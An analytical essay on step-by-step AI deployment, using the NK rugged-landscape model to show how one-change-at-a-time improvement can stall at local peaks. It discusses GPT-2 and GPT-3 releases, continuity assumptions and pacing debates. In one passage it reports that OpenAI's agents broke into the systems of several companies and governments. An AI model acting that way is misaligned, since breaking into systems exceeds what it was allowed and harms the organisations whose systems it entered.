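# When step-by-step AI deployment gets stuck: rugged landscapes and the limits of trial and error

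## What is iterative deployment, and what is a rugged landscape?

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using what people learn from each step to decide the next. A developer releases a system, or opens an existing one to more users, watches what happens, fixes what went wrong and then takes the next step. Most engineering works in roughly this way. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes this approach as trying designs, finding out what goes wrong, and repeating until something works.

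A careful developer who checks every step accurately and keeps only the improvements can still end up with a bad result, because the effect of one choice often depends on others. Someone who changes one choice at a time may reach a point where every single change makes things worse, although several changes together would make them much better. Evolutionary biologists faced the same problem, since mutation also changes organisms a little at a time. In the late 1980s, Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues built a small mathematical model of it, the NK model, which researchers who study firms and other organisations later adopted. The model needs only arithmetic, and it shows exactly how a series of improvements can stop at a poor result.

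### Two ways of releasing in steps

OpenAI has made iterative deployment an official principle. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "taking incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously", and says that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. The term "iterative deployment" covers two rather different practices.

In a staged release, a developer gives more and more people access to the same model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of outside auditors and expert red-teamers (people who deliberately attack a system to find its faults) getting access before the general public. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that a developer who hosts the system and admits only selected customers can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption.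 Nobody can do that once outsiders have the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with hosted access, planning to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

The other practice is to release a series of increasingly strong models, each replacing or joining the last. The evidence applies less directly here, because it comes from users of the old model but has to guide decisions about a new one. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

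GPT-2, the best-known early case, mixed the two. It was a language model, a program that continues a text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four versions over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (another word for the weights), came out in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and finally 1.5 billion. Between releases, staff and outside partners looked for misuse and studied how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI called this a staged release, but each stage also gave the public a larger and more fluent model.

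People who were there still disagree about whether the GPT-2 release was iterative deployment. OpenAI's later account presents it as the product of an older outlook, in which the company treated its systems with "outsized caution" because it expected a sudden leap in AI. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, calls the launch fully consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one, according to Fortune (2025). Brundage seems to be right on the plain meaning of the term.

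Whatever changes between steps, iterative deployment needs a way to check each step and reverse it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the canary release, a common way to do this in software. The developer gives the new version to a growing share of users and uses automated criteria to decide whether to continue. Warning signs, such as leaking data or an unusual pattern in an AI agent's tool calls, trigger a return to the old version. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) sets out a similar scheme for AI components in robots and other systems with bodies, in which the operator tests each upgrade in stages and restores the previous version if the upgrade fails.

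### Building the NK model

A landscape starts with N choices, each with two possible settings, 0 and 1. A configuration is one complete set of settings. Three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations, and twenty give more than a million. Every configuration has a score, which is its value on whatever measure someone is trying to raise. The score is called "fitness" in the NK literature, which has its roots in biology. Two configurations are neighbours if they differ in exactly one choice, so each configuration has N neighbours. The landscape is all the configurations together with their scores.

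The word "landscape" suggests hills and valleys, which is a useful picture up to a point. Csaszar, in *A note on how NK landscapes work* (2018), complains that many readers take an NK landscape to be a three-dimensional surface. With three choices, it is a cube with a number at each corner, and more choices give it too many dimensions to draw.

The scores come from the second parameter, K. Each choice makes a contribution to the score, and that contribution depends on the choice's own setting and on the settings of K other choices. The modeller therefore writes a table for each choice, with one number for every combination of those K + 1 settings, which makes 2^(K+1) numbers per table. The score of a configuration is the average of the N contributions:

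f(s) = (1/N) × [c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N]

Here s stands for the configuration, and each cᵢ is the number that the i-th table gives for the settings in s.

In the standard model, the numbers in the tables are random values between 0 and 1. Bull (2020), in *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model*, explains that the model assumes interactions so complicated that only random values are an appropriate description. In Bull's sample table for a choice that depends on one other, the contribution is 0.76 when both settings are 0 and 0.98 when both are 1, but only 0.23 or 0.56 when the settings differ. The better setting for this choice therefore depends on how the other is set. K measures how much of this interdependence the model contains.

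### A computer with three parts

Csaszar's own example is a portable computer with a screen (small or large), a battery (low or high capacity) and a processor (slow or fast). Writing 0 for the smaller or weaker option and listing the parts in that order, (0,0,1) means a small screen, a weak battery and a fast processor. K is 1, so each part's contribution depends on one other part:

- The screen's contribution depends on the processor, because a large screen with a slow processor is sluggish.
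- The battery's contribution depends on the screen, because a larger screen drains it faster.
- The processor's contribution depends on the battery, because a fast processor works poorly on a weak one.

For (0,0,1), the three contributions are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, which average to a score of 0.50. Swapping the fast processor for a slow one gives (0,0,0) and raises the score to 0.60. The battery still contributes 0.8 because neither the battery nor the screen has changed, so the other two contributions must together have risen from 0.7 to 1.0. The screen's contribution now comes from a different line of its table, even though the screen itself is the same.

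A designer could improve the machine by one-change search, also known as hill climbing. At each step, the designer compares the current computer with its three neighbours, moves to the best of them if it beats the current one, and otherwise stops. Starting from (1,0,0), a large screen with a weak battery and a slow processor, the designer shrinks the screen and arrives at (0,0,0), which scores 0.60. The search ends there because all three neighbours score lower. The one with the fast processor, for example, is the 0.50 machine from before. A configuration like (0,0,0) is called a local peak, meaning that no single change improves it, though a better configuration may exist elsewhere.

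The best of the eight computers has a large screen, a strong battery and a fast processor, (1,1,1), and scores 0.63. A designer who starts from (1,0,1) reaches it in one move, by fitting the stronger battery. The designer who finished at (0,0,0) started from a computer that differed only in the processor. Both designers follow the same rule and make only improvements, yet they finish with machines that have no part in common. The designer at (0,0,0) would have to change all three parts to reach the best machine, and changing any one of them first would make the computer worse.

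Altenberg (1996), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, describes several "domains of attraction" on such a landscape, which are groups of starting points that lead the search to different peaks. Kauffman's version of the search, as Bull describes it, flips one choice at random and keeps the change only if the score rises, so the random order of the flips can also affect where the search ends.

The example proves that one-change search can stop short of the best configuration, but because Csaszar chose the numbers arbitrarily, it doesn't show how often this happens or how large the loss is.

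### From smooth to rugged

At one extreme, K = 0, each choice's contribution to the score depends only on that choice. Flipping a choice then changes the score by the same amount whatever the other settings are. A designer can therefore settle the choices separately, in any order, and reach the best configuration after at most N changes. Leaving ties aside, the landscape has one peak, and step-by-step improvement reaches it from any starting point.

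If K = N − 1, each contribution depends on every choice, so flipping one choice replaces all N contributions with new random numbers. A designer therefore can't use a configuration's score, however high, to predict the scores of configurations one flip away.

Between the extremes, a flip replaces only some of the contributions. Each contribution depends on its own choice and K others, so each choice affects, on average, its own contribution and K others, and one flip replaces about K + 1 of the N contributions. With twenty choices and K = 3, a flip replaces about four contributions and leaves sixteen unchanged, which keeps neighbouring scores fairly close. As K rises, each flip replaces more contributions, and neighbouring scores become less similar. A rugged landscape is one where neighbouring scores can differ a great deal, which gives it many local peaks.

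### What the parts stand for in AI deployment

A developer who releases an AI system makes many choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many of the available safeguards, including removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to resist malicious users, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. Developers also decide who gets access and what the usage rules permit. Each choice has more than two settings, but treating them as on or off is a reasonable first approximation.

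| In the NK model | In the computer example | In AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Screen, battery or processor | A training method, a safeguard, a rule about access or use |
| Neighbour | The same computer with a larger screen | The same system with one more filter, or open to one more group of users |
| Score | How well the computer performs | How safe the system is, or how safe and useful, on some chosen measure |
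| Check | Working out the average from the tables | Tests before release and monitoring afterwards |

In a hypothetical example of a local peak, a company runs a chatbot that answers biology questions, and it judges the service by harm and usefulness together. It is considering a strict filter that blocks dangerous topics for anyone without verified credentials, and a scheme for verifying the credentials of professional researchers. The filter alone blocks everyone from these topics, including researchers, so the service loses much of its value. Verification alone takes money and effort but changes nothing, because all users still get the same answers. With both, only vetted users get sensitive answers. If the company tests one change at a time, it will correctly reject each one based on the evidence from that test.

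Widening access to a fixed model is quite like moving to a neighbouring point on the landscape. Releasing a stronger model is less so, because it usually brings new training and new safeguards at once, which is closer to changing many choices together. The new model may also change what the old safeguards contribute.

The score needs the most care, because one-change search raises whatever the developer measures, and an easily measured quantity may leave out the danger. *Governed Capability Evolution* reports an experiment with repeated upgrades to AI components. Installing every upgrade without checks gave a final task success rate of 72.9 per cent, against 67.4 per cent for a policy that checked each upgrade before use, but it also put every unsafe upgrade into service. A developer who tries to measure risk still has to combine several kinds of it into one judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier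 AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem when some risks are harder to measure than others and the risks depend on one another.

The landscape model is an analogy for AI deployment. Developers have no contribution tables to consult, and only evidence about AI systems can show whether real safeguards interact as strongly as the parts of a rugged NK landscape. In *How to use Fitness Landscape Models*, Marks and colleagues (2019) adapted a landscape model to study collective decisions and concluded that they could transfer its formal structure but not the meaning attached to it. For AI, the ideas of configuration, neighbour and local peak help set out the problem, but numbers from a simulation apply only to that simulation.

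### Traps and cliffs

A search is trapped when it stops at a local peak whose score is too low to be acceptable. Whether a peak is a trap therefore depends on the minimum acceptable score as well as the shape of the landscape. The designer whose computer scored 0.60 instead of 0.63 has succeeded if the buyer requires at least 0.55, but is trapped if the buyer requires 0.62, because no single change will raise the score.

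In AI safety, reaching an acceptable level of safety matters more than finding the safest possible configuration, which nobody needs and nobody could recognise. Several companies have published frameworks that take this approach, tying release decisions to levels of risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's framework allows release at moderate risk with suitable safeguards, forbids it at high risk and stops development at critical risk. Microsoft's allows deployment at low or medium risk and requires further review and mitigation above that. The same report observes that such frameworks typically lack explicit numerical thresholds for risk, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power. Vague thresholds make it hard to tell whether a developer has reached a configuration that is safe enough or is stuck at one that isn't.

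A search can also fail at a cliff, where one small change causes a very large fall in the score. A trapped developer has a working system and a record of sound decisions, but no single change improves the system. The damage from a trap is the lasting gap between that system and an acceptable one. At a cliff, the damage happens all at once, during a search that may have been going well. The remedies can conflict, because escaping a trap may take a larger change than anyone would like to make near a cliff.

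Keeping only the changes that help gives less protection against cliffs than it seems to. In the NK model, a designer can check a neighbour's score before moving, so considering a terrible neighbour does no harm. A developer may be able to learn a configuration's score only by releasing it, and by then a bad one has already done harm. If the harm was limited and the old version can be restored, the developer can go back, having learned something. But some outcomes can't be reversed, and OpenAI's own list of possible failures includes "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI, addresses such outcomes in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know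 how to build it without that result, rather than work it out as they go.

The NK model also limits how far a single flip can lower the score. Each contribution can change by at most 1, so a flip that replaces four of twenty contributions can lower the score by at most 4/20, or 0.2. Real systems don't guarantee such a limit. A single setting, such as whether outsiders can download the weights, may determine whether most of the other safeguards work at all.

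## Why do AI developers favour releasing systems step by step?

The main argument for iterative deployment assumes that AI progresses gradually. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI describes two ways the world could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do cognitive work at least as well as people. In a discontinuous world, AGI arrives at a single moment, when systems that could only solve toy problems become able to change the world. Developers can do little beforehand except practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one.

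OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump in AI and now expects continuous progress. If progress is continuous, a developer who holds back a fairly harmless system gives up lessons that it will need for a more dangerous one. OpenAI compares the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test because people's reactions depended on which view they held. Those who expected a sudden jump thought the release was bad for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

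### Three benefits

OpenAI claims that iterative deployment helps developers learn about misuse and failure, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit from AI. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first has the most support.

Much of the evidence for step-by-step release comes from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020 through a hosted service. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malware. It went on to stop hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the texts its models could produce, because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people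 writing long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

These are the company's own findings about a service it could monitor and withdraw, and they cover only the misuse it detected. Still, they show that real users did things researchers had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that limited internal use of a model revealed failures that its tests had missed.

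OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has drawn a stronger conclusion. In November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several companies and governments, Altman called the incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story. The companies had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's learning process. The GPT-3 record supports a weaker conclusion, because although release revealed misuse that earlier research had missed, more testing in a controlled setting might have revealed some of it too.

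The second benefit is time. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand what is happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gives more concrete examples. If models make it easier to create a new pathogen, society needs defences that work against any pathogen. As models get better at hacking, people need to use them quickly to secure critical infrastructure and widely shared software. Releasing a system in steps only gives other people a chance to build these defences, and they may be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

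The third benefit, wider access, is a reason to release AI, but not particularly a reason to release it in small steps. A developer who cared only about spreading the benefits would release everything at once. Altman adds the political argument that widespread access keeps a handful of companies from holding all the power. According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also thinks the benefits justify accepting some harm. That may be a reasonable trade when the harm is limited, but it means weighing access against safety rather than using access to achieve it.

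### How smooth is AI progress?

OpenAI's statement mostly asserts that progress is continuous. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defend the idea in detail in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with the computing power, data and research effort put into AI development. If this holds, developers can test their safety methods on today's systems and discover mistaken beliefs as capabilities grow. They can also plan for the capabilities they foresee in the next few increases in scale, without needing a method that would work on arbitrarily powerful AI.

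Shah and colleagues' assumption allows for sudden improvements, as long as the model doesn't go from complete inability to reliable performance in one jump. These improvements must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and each must be limited to a narrow skill. For example, a model that suddenly excels at one part of a complicated attack will probably still fail at other parts.

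Shah and colleagues support the assumption with the history of technology, in which large jumps are rare, and with evidence from AI benchmarks. They cite Owen, who could predict average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, but when Shah and colleagues searched the literature, they found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance to more than 90 per cent between one model and the next. In their two examples, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, the newer model used roughly ten times the computing power or more.

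This is decent evidence that general capability doesn't usually jump suddenly. It is less reassuring about particular dangers, since an error of 20 points could easily be the difference between a model that fails at a dangerous task and one that often succeeds. Shah and colleagues point out that users may also discover a new technique that makes an already released model much more capable. Many people would then suddenly have capabilities that no safety test had covered, even though the developer had changed nothing.

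This evidence also does not map directly onto the landscape of the NK model, because continuity in the DeepMind sense concerns what models can do, while a configuration's score depends on how capabilities, safeguards and rules work together. Safety could therefore drop suddenly even if capability rises smoothly, for example when a model that gets steadily better at finding security holes becomes able to get past a particular barrier.

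Shah and colleagues also make no assumption about calendar time. They think AI may come to do much of the research on AI, making the inputs grow very fast. Capabilities could then rise sharply within months while remaining continuous relative to the inputs. They answer that AI would also do much of the safety research, so preparation could keep up. That might preserve the first of OpenAI's benefits, learning from each system. It does much less for the second, because voters and parliaments adapt in calendar time.

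Recent statements from Anthropic and OpenAI show that both companies now accept that small steps may not be enough if they come too quickly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can catch up. Altman also supported pacing and accepted that shifting focus towards safety would involve a trade-off, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

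### An older argument

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the general case for small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Textbooks told officials to set out all their goals, list every option and work out all the consequences. Lindblom argued that nobody can do this for a complicated problem. Competent officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. A small change resembles earlier changes, so experience helps them predict its effects, and they can correct a mistake at the next step. This is close to one-change search, and Lindblom recommended it because nobody can see the whole landscape. He also admitted that officials who work this way may overlook excellent policies because no chain of small steps from the present one suggests them.

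David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring technologies that stay correctable, with faults that show up early and cost little to fix. By this standard, a hosted AI model is better than one whose weights anyone can download, but even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw as more businesses depend on it.

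In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how US regulators had dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and asked why so few of the feared disasters had happened. Plain trial and error was only part of their answer. In the better cases, regulators began with strict precautions, tested the most worrying risks in advance, and relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. For example, in 1976 the National Institutes of Health required laboratories to contain their gene-splicing experiments and banned some kinds outright, then loosened the rules over the following years. Altman's 2026 principles likewise commit OpenAI to start with caution under uncertainty and loosen constraints as evidence comes in.

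### Who has to prove what?

That order is central to the dispute over the GPT-2 passage in OpenAI's 2025 statement. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage says that none of the caution in 2019 depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that many security experts thanked OpenAI for it at the time. The history matters to Brundage because, if the company remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, people who raise concerns will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping".

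OpenAI seems to have edited the passage. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2 and showed caution "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power. The current text says it "initially didn't release" the model, and describes such caution as a source of safety lessons in a discontinuous world. Altman has since partly accepted Brundage's history, writing in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Brundage's argument is stronger, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small, and this one delayed the full release by nine months.

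OpenAI's stated policy on the burden of proof has also changed. Its 2025 statement accepted that some future models might be too risky for general release, in which case OpenAI might restrict them to trusted users or release only tools that the AI had developed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, goes further and proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. That puts the burden on the developer, at least on paper. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, criticises this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. How much the proposal would limit developers depends largely on what counts as sufficient and who decides.

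Critics often make a related point by comparing AI with medicine. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounts to "reckless experimenting on the public", which no other industry could get away with. Drug companies also work in steps. They give a new drug to a few volunteers, then to larger groups of patients, and keep watching for side effects after it goes on sale. But the volunteers have agreed to take part, and an outside regulator must find the drug safe and effective before the public can buy it. The comparison is therefore an argument about consent and who should approve the next step, rather than a reason to reject small steps.

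Developers can reply that a trial can cover a drug's few intended uses, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. The experience with GPT-3 supports this reply. But some of the unlisted uses may be dangerous, which is a reason to widen access slowly.

### How small is a small step?

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a more technical objection with Nolan. Iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little each time, but OpenAI's new systems may differ a lot from earlier ones. Even the cautious GPT-2 release took large steps by this standard, since each new version had roughly two or three times as many parameters as the last.

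Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had suggested a remedy in 2023, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A training run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages. A developer could release these one after another, so that the public would get frequent small improvements instead of occasional major upgrades. This would answer much of Trager's objection if the developer had time to learn from each checkpoint before releasing the next. If the checkpoints came out faster than anyone could study them, the releases would in effect be one large step.

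### What the case assumes

The argument for iterative deployment depends on four assumptions:

- Small changes have small effects. Otherwise, experience with one configuration says little about its neighbours, and a modest step can end in disaster.
- Developers can undo their errors. Published weights are one exception and a catastrophe is another, and some critics argue that with sufficiently powerful AI the first serious error could also be the last.
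- Developers notice their errors. John Wentworth's main objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is that they won't fix a problem they can't see.
- There is time to correct an error before the next step, or before the harm spreads. Fast progress and competition both reduce that time.

The assumptions are separate, so evidence for one does little to support the others. The continuity that DeepMind's researchers defend concerns capabilities, not safety as a whole, so it bears mostly on the first assumption and supports even that only partly. Slower progress helps with the fourth assumption but can't reverse a leak of model weights.

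Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a good result. Csaszar's computer designer, who could check and reverse every small change and had no deadline, met them all and still got stuck at a local peak.

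## When does changing one thing at a time get stuck?

How strongly the choices interact largely determines how often one-change search gets stuck and how much performance it loses as a result. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out the two extremes of the NK model, and simulations and a few proofs cover some of the cases in between.

### Counting the peaks

With K = 0, a designer who starts five changes away from the single peak can make them in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and the score rises at every step. When the changes are interdependent, most of these orders can include a step that doesn't raise the score. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment on five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. Only 18 of the 120 possible orders raised resistance at every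 step.

With K = N − 1, every configuration has its own independent random score. A configuration is a local peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 configurations is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of a local peak is 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2^N configurations, the expected number of local peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), which is about 93 for ten choices and about 49,932 for twenty.

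These formulas bear on an old disagreement in biology. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, feared that a landscape's many local peaks would keep a population from reaching the highest one. As *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) recounts, Ronald Fisher argued that a configuration with more neighbours has to be fitter than more of them to be a peak, so most configurations should have some way up. Both had a point, because going from ten choices to twenty cuts the share of configurations that are peaks from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21 but multiplies the number of peaks by more than 500.

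The number of peaks is much harder to calculate for values of K in between. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, studied landscapes where the effect of each choice depends on the next K choices in a ring. For K = 1, their bounds imply that each added choice multiplies the expected number of peaks by between 1.14 and 1.21 in the long run. Individual landscapes can be very far from the average. In 1,000 simulated landscapes with N = 96 and K = 1, the number of peaks ranged from 128 to about 32 million.

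The number of peaks also depends on which choices interact. Kauffman's early simulations suggested that this made little difference, but Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, showed that the number grows differently when each choice interacts with its neighbours than when it interacts with others picked at random. Even a developer who knew N and K would therefore have only a rough idea of the number of peaks.

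### How good are the peaks?

Having many peaks does little harm if most of them are high. In the simplest example of how interdependence affects their height, twenty choices form ten pairs, and each choice depends only on its partner (K = 1). Each pair has four possible settings, which form a square, and each setting has its own random score.

In two cases out of three, the best and second-best settings are next to each other on the square, so the pair has only one peak and changing one thing at a time finds it. In the remaining third, the two are at opposite corners and both are peaks. A search from a random start is then equally likely to stop at either. Overall, the search finds the best setting five times in six. If contributions are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best setting of a pair averages 0.71 and the second-best 0.56, so the search averages 0.69.

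Without any interdependence, it would average only 0.67, because each choice contributes the better of two random numbers. A little interdependence helps because each pair then has four combinations, few enough that the search usually finds the best one.

The table compares this case with the two extremes. The figures are averages for twenty choices and a search that starts at random, tries random flips and keeps the improvements. The figures for K = 19 are approximate, except for the number of peaks.

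| | K = 0 | K = 1, in pairs | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local peaks | 1 | 18 | 49,932 |
| Improvements before the search stops | 10 | 9 | 3 or 4 |
| Score where the search stops | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Score of the best configuration | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The best configuration gets better as K rises, because there are more distinct combinations and the best of them is, by chance, very good. But the search gets worse at finding it. At K = 19, the search stops after three or four improvements, having tried only a few dozen of about a million configurations.

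Peliti (1995), in *Fitness Landscapes and Evolution*, gives a short argument for why these searches end so soon. On a fully random landscape, each improvement roughly halves the share of configurations that are still better. Once that share falls to about 1/N, where N is the number of choices, the current configuration probably has no better neighbour. This takes about log₂N improvements, which is about four for twenty choices and ten for a thousand. Each improvement also takes about twice as many tries to find as the last.

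Short searches also occur in nature. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) applied the model to the immune system, which improves its antibodies by mutation during an infection. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) reports that this process typically stops after six to eight changes to the DNA, but notes that nobody had tested all the neighbours to confirm that the cells had reached a peak.

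If the minimum acceptable score is 0.60, most searches at K = 19 succeed. If it is 0.70, roughly 800 of the million configurations are acceptable, but a search that changes one thing at a time ends at one of them only about 3% of the time.

### The complexity catastrophe

In *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes* (1987), Kauffman and Levin reported that, for a wide class of systems, the peaks a search can reach fall towards the average score as the system becomes more complex. Kauffman later called this the complexity catastrophe. On a fully random landscape, a search that changes one thing at a time stops at a score of about 0.63 with twenty choices, 0.58 with a hundred and 0.53 with a thousand. A configuration picked at random averages 0.50.

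This happens because a score is an average of N random contributions. As N grows, these averages cluster more tightly around 0.5, so exceptional configurations become very rare. The search makes only about log₂N improvements, which grows too slowly to make up for this. Each flip also replaces every contribution, so the search can't improve one part of the system and keep that gain while it works on another.

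The catastrophe occurs only if K grows with N. If a thousand choices come in 500 pairs, the search still averages 0.69, because each pair does as well as it would alone. Durrett and Limic use similar reasoning for larger groups, treating each group of K + 1 choices as a small, fully random landscape. This suggests that peaks exceed the average by an amount proportional to √(log(K + 1)/(K + 1)), which shrinks slowly as the groups get bigger but doesn't depend on how many groups there are. If AI safeguards behaved the same way, adding more of them would do little harm to the search as long as each affected only a few others.

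With ten pairs, the search reaches a good average score but finds the best setting of every pair only 16 per cent of the time. Only 42 per cent of starting points have any improving route to the best configuration, and this share shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows. Srivastava and colleagues make the same point about NK landscapes in general. When K is small compared with N, the landscape has fairly few peaks for its size, yet improving routes between distant configurations practically disappear. Such routes are more common on a fully random landscape, where any other flip reshuffles the scores and may open a way round an obstacle, whereas no change elsewhere can remove the obstacle created by a pair with two peaks.

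A developer can accept missing the best configuration. The bigger problem is that the NK model averages the scores of its parts, so nine good pairs make up for a bad one. A safety system may not work that way, because an attacker needs only one weak spot. With ten pairs, the chance that at least one gets stuck at its second-best setting is 84 per cent.

### A peak that takes too long to reach

Besides stopping too early, a search can fail by taking too long. It may need many more improving steps to reach a peak than there are choices, because it can make a change and later reverse it, with both moves raising the score.

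Kaznatcheev gives an example with three choices. Changing the first two together would make things better, but changing either alone makes things worse. After the third choice is changed, the other two can be changed one at a time, and each change is an improvement. Changing the third choice back is then also an improvement, so the search takes four steps to make two changes. On a large landscape, such detours can add up.

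Kaznatcheev proved that for any K of 2 or more, some NK landscapes have starting points from which every improving path to a local peak is exponentially long. Finding a local peak on NK landscapes with K of 2 or more is also as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of problems where checking for a better neighbour is quick but finding a configuration without one may not be. If some problems in that class can't be solved quickly, as most computer scientists assume, then no method can quickly find a local peak on every landscape with K = 2.

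Even when a landscape has only one peak, reaching it can take a long time. Kaznatcheev describes landscapes where a path of fewer than N steps leads to the top from any starting point, but a search that picks improvements at random will usually take far longer. In later work, quoted by Srivastava and colleagues, Kaznatcheev gives a case with 120 choices where a search making one improvement every second would need more time than has passed since the Big Bang.

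Kaznatcheev built these worst cases on purpose, and typical random landscapes are nothing like them. Srivastava and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, or exist there at all. The same is true of AI deployment. Still, the result means that a developer whose last twenty changes were all improvements can't conclude that the system is nearly as good as it will get, because the record would look the same near the start of a path with thousands of steps. A company that makes one substantial release a month couldn't finish such a path.

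### Getting unstuck by taking turns

One way to escape a local peak is to change many choices at once, but this has its own drawbacks. Chanda and Yayavaram (2021), in *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe*, tried a less drastic search that still changes one choice at a time but allows temporary losses.

The program divides twenty choices into four groups of five. At each step, it picks a choice at random and flips it if this raises the group's combined contribution, even if the total score falls. It also keeps a record of the configuration with the highest total score so far and returns it at the end. In a company, this would be like letting each department try changes that improve its own results, while head office adopts a new arrangement only if the whole company does better.

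Chanda and Yayavaram ran the search for 1,000 steps on each of 10,000 landscapes for every setting. Its average score fell by about 1 per cent between K = 3 and K = 19, compared with about 8 per cent for ordinary one-change search. It also finished further from where it had started. They conclude that the complexity catastrophe is not inevitable.

The method works at high K because it rarely runs out of moves. When one group flips a choice, the contributions of the other groups change too, which gives them new moves to try. At low K the groups barely affect one another, so the method soon runs out of moves and does worse than ordinary search. It is clearly better only above K = 5.

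At K = 19, taking turns probably accounts for little of the gain. The landscape is fully random, so one configuration's score doesn't help predict another's, and only the number of configurations a search examines can matter. Picking 1,000 configurations at random and keeping the best would give a score of about 0.70, well above the 0.63 of ordinary one-change search, which does badly mainly because it stops so soon. At middling values of K, neighbouring scores still resemble each other, so the choice of moves could matter more, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the longer search.

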